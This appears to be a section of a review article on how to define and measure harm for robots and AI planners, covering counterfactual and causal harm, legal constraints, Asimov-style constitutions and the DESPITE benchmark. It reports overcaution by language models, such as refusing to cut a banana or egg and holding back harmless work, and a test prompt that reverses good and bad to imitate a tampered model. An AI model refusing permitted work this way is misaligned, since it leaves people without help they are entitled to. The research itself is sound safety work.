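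$$\sum_{\langle G,i\rangle \in H} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ from } \delta(s_0,\pi)\,\big]$$

In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. It can clean up to three squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The ordinary plan changed 17 facts that the goal didn't mention, and the plan with the fewest changes altered 13. Both cut the animals off from all three destinations. The plan that minimised the number of goals the animals could no longer achieve cut them off from only one. Minimising change is therefore a poor way to protect particular agents.

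They also count a plan as having a side effect if an animal can still reach its goal, but not by the route it had planned. This protects others from having to replan.

Finding the truck plan that minimised lost goals took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for the ordinary plan. In a warehouse problem, tripling the number of objects by adding irrelevant duplicates raised the preparation time from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds. The method also protects only the next agent to act and can't handle other agents acting at the same time.

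The score doesn't need a list of harms, but it does need a list of goals, and a burglar's goals count as much as anyone else's unless someone gives them a lower weight. It compares outcomes with the starting state, so if the owner could have picked up the vase at the start and the belt breaks it while the robot is busy, the score counts this against the robot's plan.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

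A robot that gives medicine can't treat every change or lost option as a harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from a common philosophical account in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Under this account, a drug that slows a patient's decline benefits her.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Treatment 1 saves $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ of patients, the same proportion as treatment 2. They say doctors nevertheless prefer treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

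The harm calculation uses three independent facts about each patient. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2.

With treatment 1, a patient dies only if they are resistant and not robust. These patients would have died anyway, so the harm is 0. With treatment 2, every allergic patient dies, including the robust ones who would have recovered. The harm is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$.

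| Per 1,000 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Survive because of the treatment | n/a | 300 | 400 |
| Die because of the treatment | n/a | 0 | 100 |

In general, let $a$ be the action the agent took, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the outcome, $U$ the person's utility, and $\bar a$ a default action chosen as the baseline. The harm is

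$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

This is the average utility the person lost compared with what would have happened under the default. The formula excludes cases where the default would have been worse, which count as benefits. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. For treatment 2, the gain is $0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$, the same as for treatment 1.

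The figure of 0.1 depends on robustness and allergy being independent. If every allergic patient were robust, the harm would be 0.2, and if none were, it would be 0. Survival rates would be the same in all three cases, and researchers can't distinguish them in a trial because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The harm of 0 for treatment 1 likewise depends on knowing that a failed treatment leaves the disease to run its course.

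The choice of default matters as much. Suppose a patient dies untreated. If a bystander with no duty of care failed to treat them, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is 0. If a doctor failed to give treatment 1 when the guidelines required it, the default is treatment 1. That treatment would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the doctor's harm is 0.6.

### Agents that consider only outcomes

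To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues have it maximise $U - \lambda h$, which is utility minus a harm penalty. With any positive $\lambda$, the agent prefers treatment 1.

Scoring deaths after treatment 2 lower than deaths after treatment 1 might be easier, but it works only where treatment 2 causes the allergic reactions. In another population, treatment 1 might cause the reactions and treatment 2 might sometimes do nothing. Survival would remain 80% for both, but the agent would still avoid treatment 2 and choose the treatment that kills people who would have lived.

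Richens and colleagues prove a general version for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If the user cares to some degree about outcomes under the default action and two others, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes the objective "strictly harmful". An agent can then maximise the objective by choosing an action when another would be at least as good for the user and cause less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help unless its designers also change the objective.

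The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not how likely it is. It also compares an agent that sees only outcomes with one that knows the correct causal model, which trial data alone can't supply. After the treatments swap roles, the harm-averse agent chooses correctly only if somebody has told it about the swap. The theorem is a good reason to give agents causal knowledge, but it doesn't show how to obtain it.

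The penalty $\lambda h$ is also a weight, so a large enough expected return can outweigh it. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's \$80 investment, which has an expected return of \$100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20 or make a trade that adds a certain \$10. An agent that penalizes variance never makes the trade and may cancel the investment. A harm-averse agent makes the trade only if $\lambda$ is above about 11.9. With $\lambda = 10$, it multiplies the stake by 20, for an expected return of \$2,000 and an expected harm of about \$158.

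Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. A lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%, compared with the dose that improved symptoms most. Those figures come from the fitted model, not from a trial that compared the two doses for harm.

### Actual causes and a default utility

Suppose a robot smashes the vase a moment before it would have fallen off the belt. Under the inaction baseline, the robot did no harm because the vase was about to break anyway, but most owners would disagree. Philosophers call this *preemption*. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball hits him.

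Their solution uses a broader account of causation. To test whether the robot broke the vase, one changes the robot's action while holding some other facts as they actually were. One fact that may be held fixed is that the fall didn't break the vase. If the robot doesn't smash the vase and the fall doesn't break it, the vase survives, so the robot was the *actual cause* of the breakage.

They also replace the default action with a default utility $d$, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

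- **H1.** The outcome's utility is below $d$.
- **H2.** For some alternative action, choosing this action over that one caused this outcome instead of a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, that alternative would not really have led to something worse (H3).

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, he doesn't harm Robin. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them. A waiter in the United States has reason to expect a tip, so a customer who leaves none harms him. In a European country where people don't usually tip, the same customer does no harm, even if the two models are otherwise identical.

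H3 matters in the case of an autonomous car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer gave the car two options, steering into the fence or not intervening. Beckers and colleagues find that the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because not intervening would have been worse. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right and the model includes that third option, the car did strictly harm him, so the verdict depends on which actions the modeller includes.

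The same applies to a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out. If the model contains no gentler way of saving her, the rescuer did no harm. If the model contains a gentler way, whether the rescuer harmed her depends on whether the default outcome is that she survives unhurt or only that she survives.

### Cases that separate the two definitions

Beckers and colleagues object that comparing an action with a default can excuse too much harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe reaction, the obvious default is to prescribe that drug, so the comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the recommended action. Someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug.

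Their counterexamples are of the opposite kind. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's inaction was an actual cause of the death and counts as a harm. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

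In another case, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had before, so if that is the default utility, H1 is not met and the theft does not count as a harm. Richens and colleagues can count it as one by ignoring the theft's effect on Eve. They call this a *path-specific* harm, and the same approach also works for the smashed vase. Beckers and colleagues object that without a principle for choosing which effects to ignore, modellers can adjust the result to suit themselves.

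The two treatments show most clearly how the definitions differ. Because H2 allows any alternative, a patient who dies after treatment 1 counts as harmed if treatment 2 would have saved them. With survival as the default utility and all three options in the model, treatment 1 harms the patients who are resistant, not robust and not allergic, which is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ of all patients. Treatment 2 harms the allergic patients whom treatment 1 would have saved, which is also $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. The difference that made doctors prefer treatment 1 therefore disappears, but it returns if the modeller compares each treatment only with no treatment.

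In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to measure the amount of harm. As Richens and colleagues describe it, the measure takes each alternative that would have led to a better outcome and finds how far the actual outcome falls below either that better outcome or the default, whichever is lower. The amount of harm is the largest of these gaps. When an action puts many people at risk, Beckers and colleagues argue that we should not always weight each person's harm by its probability and add up the results. In medicine, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) examined what "harm" should mean when doctors tailor treatments to individual patients.

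Actual causation also takes a lot of computation, because a program may have to try every alternative action with each possible set of facts held fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect real models of harm to have few variables. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses.

### What would settle the choice

Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of judging whether something caused harm. A doctor choosing a treatment for future patients wants to know how often it kills people who would otherwise have lived. A court deciding whether a thief should pay damages may not care that somebody else has already reimbursed the victim. The same robot may need one baseline for planning and another for an accident report.

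Some baselines are also easier to check than others. A robot can record the starting state, and engineers can test a prediction about inaction by leaving the robot switched off and watching the belt. But nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular treated patient without the treatment, so a designer might only be able to estimate a range for counterfactual harm, even if everyone agreed it was the right measure.

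Better formulas won't settle the rest, because situations with the same formal structure can call for different verdicts. The American and European waiters who get no tip are one such pair, and Richens and colleagues give another. In one case, a thief steals \$1 from Bob, which prevents a second thief from stealing \$2. In the other, Alice can't rescue a captive from being tortured to death, so she shoots him to spare him the pain. The equations are the same, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, and many would say that Alice didn't harm the captive. Richens and colleagues get both answers by ignoring the effect on the second thief and including the effect on the torturer. A rule that used only the equations and utilities couldn't give both answers.

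The missing information is what people are entitled to expect, such as a tip, a rescue or an unbroken vase. Where law or custom is clear, a designer can write the expectation into the model and test its verdicts on cases where the baselines give different answers. Surveys could show how widely people share the intuitions that both sides rely on. Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to choose different defaults in some cases, such as when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain. Their definition makes that disagreement explicit but does not resolve it.

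## Who supplies the description of harm

Somebody has to tell a robot that an owner expects her vase to stay whole and that a diner expects to eat his sushi. In most work so far, users or engineers have done this by listing protected conditions, forbidden states or ranked concerns. The description of harm could also come from the law, which already records many such expectations, or from a trained model, such as a large language model, that infers from the situation what would harm someone.

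### The robot that avoided heat

Robin Murphy, who works on rescue robots, once heard a researcher tell the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people. In fact the robot avoided heat sources, and people happen to be warm. Murphy tells the story in CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a blog post about an article she had written with David Woods. (CRASAR is a centre for rescue robotics.)

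A model checker might well have proved, correctly, that the robot never touches a heat source, which is an invariance property. The robot would have avoided every radiator in the building, but it might still have driven into a person wearing a thick winter coat. Unlike the false beliefs that can mislead a verified agent, this problem can occur even when the sensor detects heat perfectly, because the constraint protects heat sources rather than people.

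Lists of protected conditions contain many stand-ins for what they are meant to protect. Weld and Etzioni's constraint protected a file's existence as a stand-in for the user's work, so the softbot could erase the file's contents and still comply.

Murphy and Woods argue that the First Law is moot because robots can't reliably recognise people, work out what they intend, or interpret a scene in context. Their other objection would apply even to a robot with perfect senses. The First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, but legally a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it.

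"Beyond Asimov: The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics" proposes a different first law, which forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This requires, for example, a recorder that shows what the robot was doing before an accident and a planned response to losing its radio signal.

Computer vision has improved greatly since 2009, which weakens the first objection. The second objection doesn't depend on the technology, but it mainly determines who is responsible for a bad description of harm. An engineer who has to show that a robot meets a safety standard still needs to state what the robot must not do.

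### Teaching a language model the engineers' list

Engineers who have written such a list usually give it to a planner, but planners can be slow. Fan and colleagues gave OPTIC, a planner that accepts PDDL3 constraints, 48 increasingly complex block-stacking problems, with a limit of five minutes each. OPTIC solved 22 of them, while the language model GPT-5.2 solved all 48, taking under two minutes on average.

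A language model can violate a constraint it has been given, so Fan and colleagues trained smaller models to comply. They wrote safety rules, such as never overloading the ferry, for four simple domains: stacking blocks, loading cars onto a ferry, moving objects with grippers, and tightening nuts. The planner OPTIC solved 1,000 problems in each domain, and the program VAL checked every solution against the rules.

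The models first learned to imitate the checked plans from half of these problems. For the other half, they wrote their own plans, and VAL's validation result determined the reward. Apart from unreadable plans, plans that broke a safety rule received the lowest rewards, followed by plans with an impossible action and then plans that only missed the goal. A plan that broke a rule to reach the goal therefore never received a higher reward than one that kept the rules and failed.

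Before training, the two models in the main comparison solved at most 2% of the test problems in any domain. After training, the larger model, Qwen3-14B, solved 88% to 100% of the problems, depending on the domain, and broke a safety rule in at most 2%. The smaller, Llama-8B, solved 78% to 94% and broke a safety rule in at most 4%.

Each domain had only 50 test problems. A model that breaks no rules in 50 problems could still break one about 6% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test problems were new but came from the same four domains as the training problems. When Fan and colleagues restated them in ordinary English, Qwen3-14B's average violation rate rose from 0.5% to 4%.

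VAL proves that a plan obeys the written rules, assuming the actions are described correctly. How often the model writes such a plan is known only from testing. A robot could check every plan with VAL before acting and ask the model for another if the plan fails. In a test of this setup, Qwen3-14B succeeded on 97.5% of problems and needed 1.16 attempts on average.

The researchers decided what was unsafe, and their rules mostly concern the order of steps and the use of equipment. The training taught the models to follow stated rules but gave them no practice at noticing dangers the rules left out.

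### Law as a planning constraint

The law is an attractive source for the description of harm because it is public and applies to every manufacturer. Fisher and colleagues used it on a small scale with the Rules of the Air. But legal rules have exceptions and often specify what somebody must do after breaking them, and a plain "never" constraint can't express either of these.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, used a logic designed for such rules, called defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can override a weaker one. They tried it on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, where the centre cell is normally forbidden. One of their rules is

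$$\text{cube} \Rightarrow_{O} \neg\,\text{in centre} \otimes \text{exit centre}$$

The arrow creates an obligation that another rule may override, and $\otimes$ means "or, failing that". The cube must stay out of the centre, but if it is already there, the robot must move it out. Standard deontic logic handled this kind of situation badly in the case of the surgeon who neglected to operate.

A coloured sign controls the exceptions. When it turns yellow, the robot has to take the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green, and a rule permitting entry overrides the prohibition. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the robot must stop.

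The planner considers many possible pushes. For each one, a learned model predicts what will happen, and a second program estimates from the prediction where the cube will be. The law-abiding version discards any push that it expects to end in a forbidden place. Waldner and colleagues compared it with a version that ignored the law and one that treated each violation as a cost, with 400 runs for each:

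| Treatment of the law | Reached the goal | Obeyed the rule about the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| A cost to weigh against progress | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| A limit on the plan | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The limit produced far more compliance than the cost, but the planner still broke it in about a third of runs. The planner applied the limit to the cube's predicted position, which was sometimes wrong. The average error was 3 cm, in cells 13 cm wide, but about one error in a hundred was larger than a cell. When the planner received the cube's exact position, compliance with the full set of laws rose from 64.7% to 93%. When it used the predicted position but kept an extra margin of 4 cm, compliance rose to 88.7%.

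The errors also led to false reports of violations. The duty to move the cube out of the centre came into force 129 times for the law-abiding robot, and on 68 of those occasions the cube wasn't in the centre. This problem is similar to the heat-source problem but milder, since the law applied to an estimate of the cube's position.

The rule "the centre cell is off-limits" is ambiguous even if the robot perceives everything perfectly. It could apply to the middle of the cube or to all of it, and to the cube's whole path or only to where it comes to rest. When Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under each reading, the law-abiding robot complied in 65.5% of them on the strictest reading and 97.8% on the most lenient. Legislators would probably never think to specify which reading they mean, so the engineer ends up deciding part of the law.

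The logic guarantees that each verdict follows from the rules and the assumed facts, and the system logs both, so an investigator can tell whether a violation came from bad reasoning or bad perception. Whether the arm obeys has to be measured, and so far this has been done only in simulation. The researchers wrote these laws themselves, and the cube could not have hurt anyone. Real laws also use standards such as "reasonable care", which are much harder to translate into logic than a forbidden cell.

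### Asimov's laws as a prompt

In 2009 some roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" A language model can take the English as input. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues tested how well this works. They use *constitution* to mean a set of written rules placed at the start of a model's prompt.

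The ASIMOV benchmark describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and proposes an instruction. In one case, a man is slicing carrots on a sharp slicer and the instruction is to forget the guard. The model classifies whether the instruction violates its constitution, and is scored on how often its answers match those of people who judged whether the instruction was undesirable. Some instructions are omissions, such as leaving a freshly mopped school hallway without a warning sign. The benchmark therefore partly covers the inaction clause, although the model never has to generate the helpful action itself.

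Sermanet and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution it had. This was meant to imitate a model that somebody had tampered with. These are some results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
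| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal conditions, Asimov's laws improved agreement by only 1.5 percentage points. "Do no harm" reached 86.3% agreement, slightly more than the laws did. Those three words barely describe harm, so the model must have supplied nearly all of the description from its training.

The laws lowered Gemini's score on the questions based on hospital injury reports from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These questions have only 163 human labels, so each difference amounts to a few answers.

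The comparison that makes the laws seem much more useful in the reversed condition is not quite fair. With a constitution, the model had to determine whether the instruction broke a rule, but without one it had to determine whether the instruction was undesirable, which is exactly the judgement it had just been prompted to reverse. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

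A language model wrote the highest-scoring constitution. The researchers took photographs of ordinary homes and offices and used models to add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table. A model then identified possible accidents in the edited images and wrote rules to prevent them. The resulting constitution has 128 entries and about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Its score comes from the same questions that ranked it first among 339 constitutions, so some of its lead may be luck. A constitution with 32 entries and about 12,500 characters scored within two points of it on average.

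To improve a rule, they had a model repeatedly invent a case in which the rule gave a bad result and add an amendment to deal with it. In one case for the First Law, a robot surgeon refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure her. The model's amendment was to minimise harm. This process greatly improved some generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse, as the table shows. "Minimise harm" also doesn't specify what to compare the harm with, which the surgeon needs to know.

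A model can also apply the rules too literally. In a live demonstration, the model objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because the egg was a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the second objection as a moral judgement on which people differ. They say that no constitution can be perfect, and that theirs are not meant for uses that need a safety guarantee.

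The benchmark measures agreement with human voters and involves no proof. The voters judged whether an instruction was desirable, which is a broader question than whether it was harmful. A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), drew its dilemmas from a model's recollection of 824 works, mostly science fiction. The model agreed with people on 95.8% of answers with generated rules and 79.4% without them. The study counted only answers on which the voters had reached a consensus, so these figures don't measure agreement on disputed cases.

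Whether an action is harmful can also depend on the robot's body, because a load that is safe for one arm may be too heavy for another. Jindal and colleagues therefore included questions about operating limits in the second version of the benchmark. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular body. *ARC* adds that Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 with a further test called ASIMOV-Agentic, but that passing this test doesn't settle what a given robot may do at a given site.

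### The knife and the child

In the ASIMOV benchmark, the model judges an instruction it is given, but a robot that plans for itself has to notice the danger in its own plan. For example, the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby" is harmless, but the robot could put the knife on a table, where the child can reach it, instead of shutting it in a drawer.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built a benchmark of 12,279 tasks like this one, called DESPITE. Each is a classical planning problem with danger added as a conditional effect. The program keeps a danger count $d$, which starts at 0. A dangerous action $a$ has a condition $c_a$ and an amount $\delta_a$, and if the robot carries it out in state $s_{i-1}$, then

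$$d_i = \begin{cases} d_{i-1} + \delta_a & \text{if } s_{i-1} \models c_a \\ d_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Putting the knife on the table adds to the count $d$ only if the child is near the table. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with $d$ still at 0. The language model's input includes the fact that the child is near the table, but not the rule that makes putting the knife there dangerous.

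Only the robot's own actions can raise the count. A robot that stands by while the child picks up a knife already lying on the table has $d = 0$. DESPITE therefore tests "do not injure" and leaves out most of "do not allow harm".

An ordinary planner has no notion that knives are dangerous, so without the hidden rule it would take the shorter route and use the table. With the rule, "$d$ is 0" becomes part of its goal. It works out that placing the knife on the table would raise $d$ and that nothing later would lower it, so it rejects that step and uses the drawer:

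1. Move to the table.
2. Open the drawer.
3. Put the knife in the drawer.
4. Close the drawer.

Weld and Etzioni's planner might first confront the conditional effect by looking for a way to get the child away from the table.

Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks for which planning programs could produce both a safe plan and an unsafe one. A planner given the hidden rule would therefore solve every task safely by construction, which makes it a poor baseline for the language models. The selection does show that every task has a safe solution, usually only one step longer than the unsafe one.

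### Good planners that miss the danger

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 language models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. A plan is *workable* if it reaches the goal, safely or not. The last column shows how often a model's plans avoided the danger, whether or not they were workable. Zhang and colleagues use this rate to measure the model's awareness of danger.

| Model | Workable plans | Share of workable plans that were safe | Plans that avoided danger |
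|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.2% | 31.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. These rates would probably be lower on the full benchmark, because the researchers chose tasks that a panel of seven models had performed poorly on.

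The 18 models with published weights have between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. Their share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while their awareness of danger stayed between 38% and 57%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because they plan better, not because they avoid danger better.

The measure of awareness probably overstates the small models' awareness. To score a plan that doesn't work, the program supplies whatever each action needs and skips actions that don't exist. An empty or nonsensical plan triggers no danger, so it counts as aware, just as an agent can satisfy *dont-disturb* by doing nothing.

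The figures for Qwen3-Coder suggest that this matters. Only 31.5% of its workable plans avoided the danger, compared with about 65% of its broken plans (calculated from the table). A more charitable explanation is that safe plans are longer and so have more chances to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues also inspected 50 plans by hand, and in every case the score matched their judgement of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger. Still, the comparison among models that plan well is more convincing, because almost all of their plans work. Their share of safe plans ranges from 48% to 81%, so planning ability doesn't guarantee that a model will notice the danger.

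Models handled dangers to privacy or social norms less well than physical ones. GPT-5 produced a safe plan for 86.9% of tasks with a physical danger and 63.5% of the others. One delivery robot, for example, interrupted a church service instead of waiting. Models also produced fewer safe plans when they had irrelevant options. With up to 64 unnecessary actions added to a task, GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its rate of safe plans fell by about 23 percentage points.

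All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced the best of them. Nobody appears to have published DESPITE scores for the leading models of late 2026. In a different test by Cui and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 rarely omitted a needed precaution but often held back unnecessarily. The 28% figure is therefore a poor guide to current models, which may miss fewer dangers and refuse more harmless work.

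### Who wrote the hidden rules

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that their checks are deterministic, so the same plan always gets the same verdict. Many earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, which can give different verdicts on the same plan. But a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the danger conditions in DESPITE, using collections of household tasks, a database of social norms and American hospital injury reports. At least one person then reviewed each task that passed the automatic checks.

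Some of the surviving judgements are open to question. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleans a television by pouring cleaning solution onto a rag. The benchmark labels this dangerous because the rag might drip, and treats spraying the solution directly onto the screen as safer, though manufacturers usually advise against spraying a screen. The knife example is also doubtful, since many children can open a drawer.

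A robot could still use a language model to write the danger conditions and a planner to enforce them. This would combine the model's broad knowledge of what hurts people with a guarantee that the plan satisfies every listed condition. Building DESPITE in effect tested the first step. Reviewers rejected 32.6% of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks, and 55.1% of those based on social norms. They rejected some tasks because the setting made no sense for a robot, so the model's error rate about danger itself was presumably lower.

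That review took place before any robot used the conditions. A robot that enters an unfamiliar kitchen needs new conditions within seconds, and nobody will be there to check them.
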